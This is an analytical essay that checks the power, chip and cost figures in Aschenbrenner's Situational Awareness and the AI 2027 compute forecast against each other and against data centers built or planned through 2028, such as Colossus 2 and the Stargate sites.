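The first two rows both use Aschenbrenner's figures, but investment per gigawatt is roughly twice as high in his world table as in his cluster table. The 2024 row is the simplest check that was possible when the essay came out, and it gives a trillion-dollar cluster little more than a third of the stated power.

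Costs would have to fall a long way to reach $10 billion per gigawatt. If computing per dollar keeps improving slightly faster than computing per watt, as it has recently, the cost would fall from Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt to about $22 billion by late 2030, and $1 trillion would buy about 45 GW.

Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* estimates that a 1 GW site costs a large cloud company $8.5 million a year per megawatt of IT power, including the cost of capital. The modeled site runs on Nvidia's GB200 systems and takes all its power from the grid. At that rate, a 100 GW site would have an annual cost of $600 to $750 billion, depending on its PUE. The cluster table lists $1 trillion as the total price of the cluster.

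Aschenbrenner anticipated part of this problem. If chips became unexpectedly efficient, he wrote, he would expect the same power and more computing. That is a fair description of how companies behave when power is what they are short of. But it keeps the 100 GW only by giving up the trillion dollars, because a developer who fills 100 GW with efficient chips has to buy about three times as many H100e. An auditor can hold only one of his three numbers fixed and then has to work out the other two:

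| Number held fixed | Chips (H100e) | Facility power | Cost at $30–50 billion per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million H100e | 100 million | 33 GW | $1–1.7 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 60–100 million | 20–33 GW | $1 trillion |
| 100 GW | 300 million | 100 GW | $3–5 trillion |

The chip and cost figures are roughly consistent with each other, but the power figure doesn't fit either. Situational Awareness allows for an error of about this size in the compute by stating that a trillion dollars might buy 4.5 orders of magnitude more than GPT-4's cluster had, instead of four. That would be about 300 million H100e. With 2030 chips, they would indeed need about 100 GW, but at today's cost per gigawatt they would still cost several trillion dollars.

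The date of the trillion-dollar cluster is doubtful too. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also projects one around 2030 by extending a trend, but that trend is the total value of OpenAI's computing, which includes chips that would never work on the same job. The paper estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times, which would delay the cluster to about 2035.

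The 100 GW figure makes more sense as a total for the whole industry. Several companies will build large training clusters, and serving users takes many more chips, so American AI could plausibly draw 100 GW around 2030 without any one cluster coming close to that. In the world table, AI power use passes 100 GW soon after 2028.

### The natural gas argument

Aschenbrenner thought that power was probably the biggest constraint on supply. US generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade, existing plants had little to spare, and a new nuclear reactor takes about ten years to build. His solution was natural gas, and he supported it with a chain of estimates:

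1. The Marcellus and Utica shale formations, around Pennsylvania, produce about 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day. This could generate just under 150 GW continuously in ordinary generators, or 250 GW in combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine as well.
2. A new well produces about 0.01 billion cubic feet a day, and a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 of them.
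3. A drilling rig completes about three wells a month, so 40 rigs could drill 1,200 in ten months. The Marcellus had about 40 rigs at the time and about 80 in 2019, so adding 40 would only restore the earlier number.
4. Gas plants cost less than $1,000 per kilowatt, so 100 GW of them would cost about $100 billion. Combined-cycle plants take about two years to build, and generators take less.

*Situational Awareness* gives too low a count of the gas wells needed for 100 GW. At 0.01 billion cubic feet a day each, its 1,200 wells would produce 12 billion cubic feet a day. Its own figures for Marcellus and Utica gas imply that 100 GW needs 14.4 billion cubic feet a day in combined-cycle plants and 24 billion in ordinary generators. A footnote uses an intermediate figure of 0.13 kWh per cubic foot, which gives 18.5 billion.

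| Plant type | Gas for 100 GW (billion cubic feet a day) | Wells needed | Drilling time with 40 rigs | What 1,200 wells could power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined cycle | 14.4 | 1,440 | 12 months | 83 GW |
| His average | 18.5 | 1,850 | 15 months | 65 GW |
| Ordinary generators | 24 | 2,400 | 20 months | 50 GW |

Another footnote contains a larger mistake. Aschenbrenner estimated that a well yields about 20 billion cubic feet over its life, and concluded that a single rig drilling two new wells a month could maintain the supply. But 12 billion cubic feet a day is about 365 billion a month, which takes 18 new wells to replace. Supplying 100 GW would take 22 wells a month with combined-cycle plants and 37 with generators. Two a month is the right number for a 10 GW cluster, so he may have carried it over from that case.

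These mistakes hardly affect his conclusion about gas. Drilling even 2,400 wells would take less time than he allowed for building the power plants, and drilling 37 replacement wells a month would occupy about 12 rigs. The fuel for 100 GW would be 40–67% of what the Marcellus and Utica produced when he wrote. That is a lot of gas, but not implausible for a country that produced 70 billion cubic feet of shale gas a day in 2020. The fuel for 10 GW would be 2–3% of that national output, which matches his "few percent".

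The power cost estimate in *Situational Awareness* leaves out the pipelines needed to bring gas to the plants. It also includes only as much generating capacity as the cluster draws, so the cluster would have to slow down whenever a plant broke down or closed for maintenance. Adding pipelines and spare capacity would raise the cost, but even a doubling to $200 billion would be small next to a $3 to $5 trillion cluster. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts generation at only about 7% of a data center's cost.

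The weak point of this plan is the supply of turbines and generators, which Aschenbrenner acknowledged would be harder to build up than gas production, though he thought it was doable. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, the three largest turbine makers together expected to sell only about 100 GW over five years, all of which his 100 GW cluster would need. SB Energy and SoftBank already plan a complex a tenth that size in Ohio, with 9.2 GW of its own gas plants, according to Compute Heat Rate's *Why Behind The Meter Data Centers Won’t Save Us*. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his forecasts, counts both the power shortage and the turn to gas among his successes.

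### How firmly he held the figures

Aschenbrenner described both tables as rough back-of-the-envelope calculations. He thought it "pretty likely" that a cluster of about $100 billion or less would be enough for AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The trillion-dollar cluster was for what comes after AGI, or for the case where AGI turns out to be harder than he expected. His table pairs $100 billion with a 10 GW cluster in 2028, but at current costs that sum buys 2 to 3.3 GW. Showing that a 100 GW cluster is impossible by 2030 would therefore disprove the largest cluster projection in Situational Awareness, but not its forecast of AGI.

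He also wrote that the problem would be much easier if developers could spread a training run over a hundred locations. Each 1 GW site would be comparable to the largest now operating, and developers could build wherever the grid had room. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a smaller case, a 10 GW run that uses the spare capacity of 23 existing gas plants, with a data center near each one. This approach gets harder as the total grows because it depends on existing plants with spare capacity. A 100 GW run would need ten times as much power, and the country would have to build most of that capacity wherever the chips were.

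Aschenbrenner's most confident claim about power was that the barriers to building trillions of dollars' worth of data centers in America are "entirely self-made". He blamed climate commitments by governments and technology companies, slow permits, utility regulation, federal rules on transmission lines, and environmental reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act. Without these, he argued, companies could use gas at once or build large solar, battery, geothermal and small nuclear projects. He wanted the government to remove them because he feared the clusters would otherwise go to Middle Eastern autocracies, which could seize the data centers or steal the models.

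Changes in law could shorten the years-long wait for permits and transmission lines. They would do much less to increase the supply of gas turbines, because the few companies that make them have to expand their factories first. Aschenbrenner's gas plan needs about 100 GW of turbines within a few years.

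## The power figures in AI 2027

*AI 2027* derives its power figures from chip production, whereas Aschenbrenner derived his from the growth of the largest cluster. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) estimated how many AI chips the world would make each year through 2027, how much power they would draw, and how many the leading company would use. His result was about 62 GW for all AI worldwide, including about 10 GW for OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leading company.

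### From chip factories to gigawatts

Dean measured chip production by area, in units the size of an H100, and expected 9 million units in 2025, 16 million in 2026 and 25 million in 2027. Newer chips also do more computation per unit of area, 1.22 times as much as an H100 for the average chip made in 2025 and 2.4 times as much for 2027. Multiplying the two figures for each year gives 11 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2025 and 60 million in 2027.

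Two late manufacturing steps, memory production and the advanced packaging that joins memory to the processor, limit growth in chip area to about 1.65 times a year. Dean expected capacity for both to double annually, then divided by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. He expected no shortage of silicon wafers before 2028, since AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production capacity in 2023.

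| End of year | Made that year (H100e) | World stock (H100e) | Watts per H100e | World AI power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 million | 4 million | 1,300 | 5 GW |
| 2024 | 5 million | 8.5 million | 1,000 | 9 GW |
| 2025 | 11 million | 18 million | 750 | 15 GW |
| 2026 | 25 million | 40 million | 700 | 29 GW |
| 2027 | 60 million | 100 million | 550 | 62 GW |

A small part of the 2027 figure depends on AI systems helping to design chips by then. Dean's usual trend would make the average 2027 chip 2.2 times as fast for its size as an H100, but he raised this to 2.4 because he expected that help. Without it, output would be 55 million H100e, and the world total would be almost 3 GW lower.

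### Why 100 million times 550 watts is not 62 gigawatts

Multiplying the 2027 stock of 100 million H100e by the 550 W in the same row gives 55 GW, 7 GW less than Dean's total of 62 GW. The 550 W is his estimate of the power per H100e for Nvidia's Rubin, which he expected to draw 3,300 W and do the work of six H100s. It applies only to chips made in 2027. If the 40 million older H100e keep drawing 29 GW and the 60 million new ones add 33 GW, the total is 62 GW.

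The same method works for the earlier years only if the auditor also removes old chips. Dean assumed that chips last about four years, and his stock grows by less than each year's output. The difference is 0.5 million H100e in 2024, 1.5 million in 2025 and 3 million in 2026. The last column below assumes that each retired H100e drew 1,300 W, the 2023 figure.

| Year | Dean's total | Stock × that year's watts | Last year's total + new chips | The same, minus retired chips |
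|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9 GW | 8.5 GW | 10 GW | 9.4 GW |
| 2025 | 15 GW | 13.5 GW | 17.3 GW | 15.3 GW |
| 2026 | 29 GW | 28 GW | 32.5 GW | 28.6 GW |
| 2027 | 62 GW | 55 GW | 62 GW | 62 GW |

With retirements included, every year rounds to Dean's figure, so this is probably close to what he did. The retirements don't quite fit a four-year life. They remove 5 million H100e by the end of 2026, although only 4 million existed at the end of 2023, and then none in 2027, when the 2 million from 2023 would be due. Retiring those 2 million would lower the 2027 total by less than 3 GW.

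The average for the whole 2027 fleet is therefore 620 W per H100e, which is the right figure for scaling Dean's forecast up or down. This average is based on the assumption that everything made in 2027 is as efficient as Rubin. If half of that year's output were like Nvidia's previous generation, at 680 W, the world would need another 4 GW.

The larger problem is that Dean's power estimates are too low throughout. He allowed 1,000 W for an H100 with its share of the data center, while the fuller calculation with servers, network and cooling gives at least 1,744 W. The conversion used earlier, 7.8 GW for 10 million H100e at the end of 2027, would put his 100 million at 78 GW, a quarter more than he estimated. For the end of 2025, the same method would give 25 GW instead of his 15 GW. The gap narrows by 2027 because Dean assumed that efficiency improves by 26% a year, slower than the recent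 rate of a third a year.

The website for *AI 2027*, a scenario by the research group AI Futures Project, lists 38 GW of AI power worldwide in 2026, with 33 GW in the United States and 6 GW for OpenBrain. Dean's supplement gives 29 GW worldwide, and its share for the leading company works out to about 4 GW. The two sets of figures probably come from different versions of the model, since OpenBrain's 2026 revenue also differs, at $35 billion on the website and $45 billion in the supplement. A comparison with real data should state which set it uses.

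### The leading company's 10 gigawatts

Dean estimated that OpenAI used about 5% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2024. He expected the leading company's share to grow about 1.5 times a year while the world's stock grew 2.25 times, so the company's computing power would grow 3.4 times a year. By December 2027 the leading company would have 15–20% of the world's stock, or 15 to 20 million H100e. These would draw 8 to 11 GW at 550 W per H100e, or 9 to 12 GW at the fleet average of 620 W. Dean's figure of about 10 GW falls within both ranges. The earlier conversion gives 12 to 16 GW.

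That growth no longer looks extreme. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts, up from 1.9 GW in 2025. Dean used OpenAI as an illustration and said the forecast for the leader could describe any of the top one to three companies.

Most of OpenBrain's 10 GW would be used in other companies' buildings. Dean expected the leader to own about 6% of the world's chips, bought for about $90 billion, and to rent the rest of the chips it used from cloud companies such as Microsoft. At 620 W, the chips it owned would draw less than 4 GW. Utility filings would therefore list the 10 GW under several companies' names.

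Readers have confused the company's chips with the world's. The blogger Friedman, for example, wrote that OpenBrain would run 100 million H100e and draw 70 GW, but 100 million H100e is the entire world stock. The calculation also uses 700 W per H100e, the rating of a bare H100 chip, which happens to be near Dean's fleet average. The 70 GW is therefore close to Dean's figure for the world, but seven times his figure for the company.

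A reader replied to Friedman that OpenBrain has 18% of 80 million H100e, or about 14 million, and cited 5.4 GW for December 2027. The reader calculated that 2.3 million Rubin chips at 3,300 W would match that computing power and draw 7.7 GW, and guessed that the 5.4 GW was an average. The reader is right about the share, but 80 million is Dean's figure for the world's stock during the last training run of 2027. That figure rises to 100 million by the end of December, and Dean's summary gives OpenBrain 10 GW.

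### How large any one site would be

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenBrain's computing in late 2025 as a network of campuses across the country, joined by fiber. The network has 2.5 million H100e and draws 2 GW, and OpenBrain is building enough to at least double it through 2026. The scenario calls the whole network a cluster but gives no size for any campus. The 2.5 million is also higher than Dean's forecast, which gave the leading company 9% of 18 million H100e at that time, or 1.6 million.

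Dean's table of training runs shows how much of the fleet is used to train one model. The number of chips is the world's stock multiplied by the company's share and by the fraction of that share used for training. The power column below uses the average watts per H100e of the stock at the time.

| Model in the story | Training period | Chips in training (H100e) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 0.24 million | 0.2 GW |
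| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 0.65 million | 0.5 GW |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 1.9 million | 1.4 GW |
| Agent-3 | Mar – Aug 2027 | 2.3 million | 1.5 GW |
| Agent-4 | Aug – Dec 2027 | 2.9 million | 1.8 GW |

In AI 2027, the training run that produces the first superhuman AI researcher needs less than 2 GW, while Aschenbrenner's table has a single 10 GW cluster in 2028. The AI 2027 figure is lower mainly because Dean expected OpenBrain to reduce training to 20% of its computing by the end of 2027, as it moved chips to experiments (35%) and to generating training data (22%). If training stayed at 40%, the last run would need almost 4 GW.

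Even that does not have to be in one place, because in March 2027 two of OpenBrain's data centers update the model while three others generate data for it. Based on Dean's shares, the first two would draw about 0.75 GW each and the other three less than 0.5 GW each, and campuses of that size already exist.

The largest single site in *AI 2027* is the Centralized Development Zone that the Chinese government builds at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. By February 2027 the zone has 2 million H100e, 40% of China's AI computing, and draws 2 GW. A chart in the scenario shows its share rising to 70% by the end of the year. If China then has 10–12% of Dean's 100 million H100e, the zone would hold 7 to 8 million. It would draw 4 to 5 GW at the world's average efficiency, or 7 to 8 GW if Chinese chips still needed 1 kW per H100e.

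### Is it 3.5% of American electricity or 10%?

Dean forecast that AI in the United States would need 50 GW by the end of 2027, or about 3.5% of the country's power capacity. He assumed that capacity would grow from 1,280 GW to 1,350 GW by then, which makes the share 3.7%. Epoch AI expected American AI data centers to need only 20 to 30 GW by late 2027.

The American share of the world total is uncertain. Dean's estimate of 50 GW out of 60 GW is 83%. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the American share of advanced chips at about 75% and forecasts no change through 2027, which would mean 45 GW. In the story, American companies have 70% in August 2027, or 42 GW. These are shares of chips held by Americans, and some of those chips may be abroad.

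The 3.5% sounds small because Dean divided by capacity. Orrerie's *The Power Bill*, citing Berkeley Lab, puts the electricity use of all American data centers in 2023 at 176 TWh. A fleet that draws 50 GW all year uses 438 TWh, about two and a half times as much.

| Compared with | Size | Share taken by 50 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in 2027, Dean's figure | 1,350 GW | 3.7% |
| Summer peak demand in 2027 | 776 GW | 6.4% |
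| Generation in 2025, drawing 50 GW 70% of the time | 4,429 TWh | 6.9% |
| Generation in 2025, drawing 50 GW all year | 4,429 TWh | 9.9% |

The peak figure comes from Goldman Sachs, which forecasts that data centers of all kinds will need 66 GW in 2027, or 8.5% of peak summer demand.

As with the 100 GW cluster, the share of generation is the right measure for questions about fuel, and the share of peak demand for questions about reliability. Dean gives the share of capacity, which isn't the right measure for either.

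The same plan can seem modest or absurd depending on the measure used. In a Bloomberg column, *Altman’s AI Power Grab Is Tone Deaf and Infeasible*, Denning (2025) compared a reported OpenAI target of 250 GW with peak demand and got roughly a third. The same target is less than a fifth of capacity, the measure Dean uses, and half of average output.

Growth is a better guide than any of these shares to whether 50 GW is feasible by a certain date. American AI drew perhaps 10 GW when Dean wrote, so he was forecasting about 40 GW of new demand in under three years. He forecast that total American capacity would grow by 70 GW over the same period. AI alone would need more than half of that growth, and much of the new capacity would be solar and wind, which add far less firm capacity.

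### What the forecast leaves out

Dean estimated how much power the chips would need, but not where it would come from. His forecast includes no power plants, grid connections, transformers or turbines, and it assumes that every chip has electricity as soon as it is delivered. If a tenth of the 2027 output had to wait for power, 6 million H100e would sit idle, at least a third of what the leading company is forecast to have.

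*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, briefly argued that energy is not a big obstacle by 2027–2028, because a country needs power only for the chips it has, and the United States could probably pull together enough capacity. It conceded that a later date for the most powerful AI would favor China, which has a big advantage in energy. Chip output does cap the demand for power, but that doesn't show that supply can keep up, and the project offered no figures on supply.

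Dean's cost figures for 2027 leave little money for the power supply. His main table lists computing hardware at $25,000 per H100e in 2025 and $15,000 in 2027. It lists total spending on AI data centers, including cooling and energy, at $400 billion in 2025 and $1 trillion in 2027. The 2027 total is realistic, at $30 billion per new gigawatt, but subtracting the hardware leaves only $3 billion per new gigawatt, down from $15 billion in 2025. Rounding may explain some of the drop. If gas plants cost the $1 billion per gigawatt that Aschenbrenner assumed, generation would take a third of the $3 billion, before any spending on buildings, cooling or grid connections.

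He was open about how uncertain the forecast is, although his labels conflict. Each section has a status line, and the summary at the top sorts the sections differently:

| Section of the forecast | Status line | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chip production | Uncertain but informed | Relatively informed, independent of the story |
| 2. Who has the chips | Uncertain but informed | Relatively informed, independent of the story |
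| 3. What the leader uses them for | A best guess | Depends far more on the story |
| 4. AI research automation | Uncertain but informed | Depends far more on the story |
| 5. Training runs, costs and power | Uncertain but informed | Depends far more on the story |

The power figures are in the fifth section, but the world total depends only on the first section and the watts per chip, so it is as well founded as anything in the forecast. The company's 10 GW also depends on the second section, and the size of its training runs depends on the third, the only one that Dean called a guess. On its website, AI 2027 says its forecasts through 2026 are much better grounded than those for 2027, when it expects AI systems to speed up AI research.

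### Revisions and later use

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times since April 2025. In July 2025 it moved its median for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. Its 2026 update reported that Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. These revisions concern AI capabilities and don't change the chip or gigawatt figures in Dean's forecast for 2027.

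A revision of the computing figures is known only secondhand, through Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), which is part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI and builds on the work of the AI Futures Project. It reports that the project's 2025 spreadsheet projected 435 GW of AI worldwide by 2030. An earlier draft gives the project's newer estimate, intended for a scenario called AI 2030, as 300 GW by 2030. The final version omits that number but follows the project in expecting slower growth.

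The 435 GW figure was already hard to reconcile with Dean's own text. He expected a wafer shortage to slow growth in chip production after 2027 from 1.65 to about 1.25 times a year. With his trends in speed and efficiency, the power of each year's new chips would then grow about 1.34 times a year from 33 GW in 2027. That would bring the world total to about 245 GW in 2030, even if no chips retire. The revised figure of 300 GW is much closer to that total.

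Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 GW by 2031, up from about 30 GW at the start of 2026. The 2026 figure is twice what Dean expected for that date. Europe 2031 checks its forecast against the supply of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. About 700 of these should exist by 2031. If half of their capacity went to AI, the chips they could make between 2026 and 2031 would draw 390 to 430 GW, which is more than the forecast requires.

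Europe 2031 gives the United States a little under 70% of the total, or about 255 GW, but does not similarly test that share against the power supply. The 255 GW equals a fifth of the country's generating capacity at the end of 2025 and half of its average output that year.

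## Comparing the scenarios with what has been built

Both scenarios are now old enough to check against real construction, as long as each forecast is compared with a measurement of the same thing. Aschenbrenner and Dean both forecast the world total. Aschenbrenner also forecast the largest single cluster, and Dean the leading company. Evidence on sites comes mostly from satellite photographs, on companies from their own disclosures, and on the world total from chip sales.

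### How Epoch AI measures a site

Epoch AI estimates most sites' power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite photographs. It learns of a site from the news, a company announcement or a permit, then looks in satellite images for features that a warehouse doesn't have: cooling equipment outside the building, a row of backup generators and a substation. It used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat a unit removes, given the number and size of its fans. It multiplies this estimate by the number of units and subtracts an allowance for heat that doesn't come from the computers.

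One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model gives 210.5 MW of cooling, and the water flow in a permit implies almost exactly the same figure. The model's results were 77% to 118% of other available estimates, although Epoch AI had tuned the model on those cases. Some errors have been larger. An early estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin treated air-cooled condensers as cooling towers and came to 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no visible fans.

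A photograph also can't show whether the chips in a finished building are running. On April 17, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the Abilene campus at 0.6 GW because four of its eight buildings looked complete. Oracle, which owns the chips there, posted on April 22 that 200 MW was operating, and the next day Epoch AI cut its figure to 0.3 GW.

Company filings are better evidence. Before its stock market listing, SpaceX disclosed the number of chips and the server power for each stage of Colossus 2. The stages total about 830 MW, and adding the usual 14% for network and management machines gives 946 MW of IT power in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the visible cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and the gas turbines about 900 MW, so three separate methods agree to within about 11%.

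### The largest sites and Aschenbrenner's clusters

Epoch AI keeps a running record of the largest AI data center by IT power. The list below adds the two most recent records, from its newer updates, and the sites that it expects to set records through May 2028:

| Date | Site | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 398 MW |
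| December 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| October 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW |
| February 2027 (planned) | Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW |
| January 2028 (planned) | Meta, Hyperion | 1,676 MW |
| March 2028 (planned) | Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,925 MW |
| May 2028 (planned) | Microsoft, Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW |

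The record has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year, doubling about every ten months. This estimate uses only the six records up to June 2026, so the doubling time could be anywhere from 8 to 13 months. Extending the trend to the end of November 2026 gives about 1,400 MW, and Colossus 2 is about 11% below that. The three sites planned for 2028 would reach only about half the trend.

That may not mean growth is slowing. Epoch AI lists only sites where construction has started and completion looks likely, and developers still have time to start others. The first buildings at Abilene took about 16 months from land clearing to operation.

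Aschenbrenner's gigawatts include cooling, so the fair comparison is with facility power. The table uses a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 where Epoch AI gives only IT power:

| Aschenbrenner's cluster | Real or planned site | Computing (H100e) | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: 100,000 H100e, 0.1 GW | Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 0.17–0.19 GW |
| 2026: 1 million H100e, 1 GW | Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.5 million | 1.5–1.7 GW |
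| 2028: 10 million H100e, 10 GW | Stargate New Mexico, late 2028 (planned) | 5.1 million | 2.2 GW |

His forecast for 2026 came true. New Carlisle passed 1 GW of facility power in March 2026 and 1 GW of IT power in October, and Colossus 2 passed a million H100e in mid-2026. However, these figures are for whole sites, not individual clusters. Colossus 2 serves Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself, and no one has shown that a single training run has used all of it.

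The 10 GW cluster forecast for 2028 is over four times the IT power of the largest plan, Fairwater Wisconsin, and nearly four times its likely facility power of about 2.7 GW. If growth returned to its 2024–2026 rate, the largest site would have about 7.8 GW of IT power at the end of 2028, or 9 to 11 GW with cooling. Reaching 10 GW would therefore require two more years of growth at that rate, and the known plans provide much less.

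He was closer on computing. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing at one site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year, almost exactly the rate he assumed. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* reports that the planned New Mexico site would have half of the 10 million H100e in his scenario. At that site's efficiency, all 10 million would need only about 4.3 GW. His power figures started too low in 2024 and grew too fast, so they happened to be about right in 2026.

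One planned project matches his 10 GW. Deutscher (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, that OpenAI had leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company. It isn't among the sites that Epoch AI expects to set records by May 2028. Abilene took about 29 months from the first land clearing to eight buildings with about 1.2 GW of facility power. To meet his date, the new campus would have to open in full, with about eight times as much power, within 28 months of the report.

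Forecasts for individual sites also differ between analysts. According to *Data Centers 2026*, from the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Companies' own targets can be higher still. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported a plan that would need about 1.4 GW of extra IT power if the chips draw as much as the last batch at Colossus 2. Colossus 2 had added 300 MW between June and late November.

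The only very large site in *AI 2027* that can be checked is the Chinese zone at Tianwan, with 2 GW in February 2027. Epoch AI puts the IT power of a site in Ulanqab that ByteDance uses at 221 MW in December 2025, and that of Huawei's Horinger site at 150 MW in February 2026. Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI covers China less thoroughly than the United States, but a site nine times the size of the one in Ulanqab would be hard to miss on satellite images.

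### Stargate so far

Stargate is a $500 billion program by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, and the best test of how announcements turn into working sites. Epoch AI counted seven American locations in April 2026, with over 9 GW of planned facility power:

| Site | Planned facility power | Construction began | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q2 2024 | Q3 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 |
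| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Q1 2026 | Q4 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | Q4 2025 | Unknown |

Abilene is the only site on this list in operation, and it is nearly on schedule. Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two opened around November 1, which would bring the site to 824 MW of IT power. That date is extrapolated from how long the earlier buildings took, and Oracle hasn't given a date for the last two.

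Plans for the other sites have changed more, so a building under construction is much better evidence for an auditor than an announced total. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that Milam County and Lordstown could together reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by about March 2027. Epoch AI now expects Milam County to be complete at the end of 2028. Lordstown is mainly a server factory, and the town has banned any more data centers. OpenAI had also planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but moved that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the neighboring 900 MW site.

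### OpenAI, Anthropic and the leading company in AI 2027

Dean's 10 GW for the leading company in December 2027 includes everything that it uses, owned or rented. The matching figure for OpenAI is the capacity that it reports across all its rented data centers, which was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these to H100e and collects forecasts for the next two years. In the table, the power figures from *AI 2027* for 2024 and 2025 are Dean's chip counts multiplied by his average watts per H100e:

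| End of year | Leading company in *AI 2027* | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.46 million H100e, 0.5 GW | 0.4 million H100e, 0.6 GW |
| 2025 | 1.6 million H100e, 1.3 GW | 1.7 million H100e, 1.9 GW |
| 2026 | 4 GW (supplement) or 6 GW (website) | 5–6 GW (outside forecasts) |
| 2027 | 15–20 million H100e, 10 GW | "low double-digit" GW (internal forecast) |

Dean's chip count for 2025 was within 10% of OpenAI's, but his power estimate was almost a third too low. The true gap is probably wider, because OpenAI's 1.9 GW is most likely IT power, which would mean 2.3 to 2.7 GW with cooling. The story itself gave OpenBrain 2 GW in late 2025, which was about right, but 2.5 million H100e, which was over 40% too many.

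The figure for 2027 looks reasonable so far. If "low double-digit" means 12 GW, OpenAI's capacity would have to grow 2.5-fold a year, slower than the threefold growth of 2024 and 2025. At the efficiency expected for late 2027, 12 GW of IT power would support about 20 million H100e, the top of Dean's range. But the 2027 figure is a company's internal forecast and may already be out of date. *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026), from the small news site Radar Digital, reports that OpenAI discussed revising it after the November US elections.

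OpenAI may not be the only company near 10 GW. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, and outside forecasts put both companies at 5–6 GW at the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis argues that SpaceX can reach 10 GW or more by the end of 2027, over five times what Epoch AI projects for Colossus 1 and 2 together.

The forecasts for 2026 deserve some caution. Two companies with 5–6 GW each would together have 10–12 GW, while the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have only 15.7 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing, so the world total is large enough to include both companies. But they would have about a third of the world's AI capacity, compared with 15–20% of its AI computing at the end of 2025.

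FutureSearch's *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have* gives a much lower forecast of about 2.2 GW for OpenAI at the end of 2027. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm that also projected revenue for *AI 2027*, added up the sites built for OpenAI under the Stargate name: 1.2 GW at Abilene, the first phases of one or two other Texas sites, and small amounts in the United Arab Emirates and Argentina. It was unsure whether to count capacity from Microsoft and the cloud company CoreWeave.

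That choice explains most of the difference. OpenAI already had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and only about 0.2 GW of it was at Abilene. Adding the other 1.7 GW would raise the forecast to 3.9 GW even if OpenAI rented no more capacity elsewhere. FutureSearch also assumed that the other Stargate sites were announced in May 2026, which left 19 months to build them, but construction at most of them began in the second half of 2025.

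### The world total

The largest disagreement is at the world level. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW, while Dean's figure for the end of that year was 15 GW. Both are peak figures, for every chip running at once. The chip counts were much closer, at about 20 million H100e sold against Dean's 18 million. At Dean's average of 833 W per H100e, 20 million would need about 17 GW, so the difference in chip count explains only about 2 GW of the gap. The other 13 GW comes from the higher power per H100e in Epoch AI's estimate, which works out to 1,500 W.

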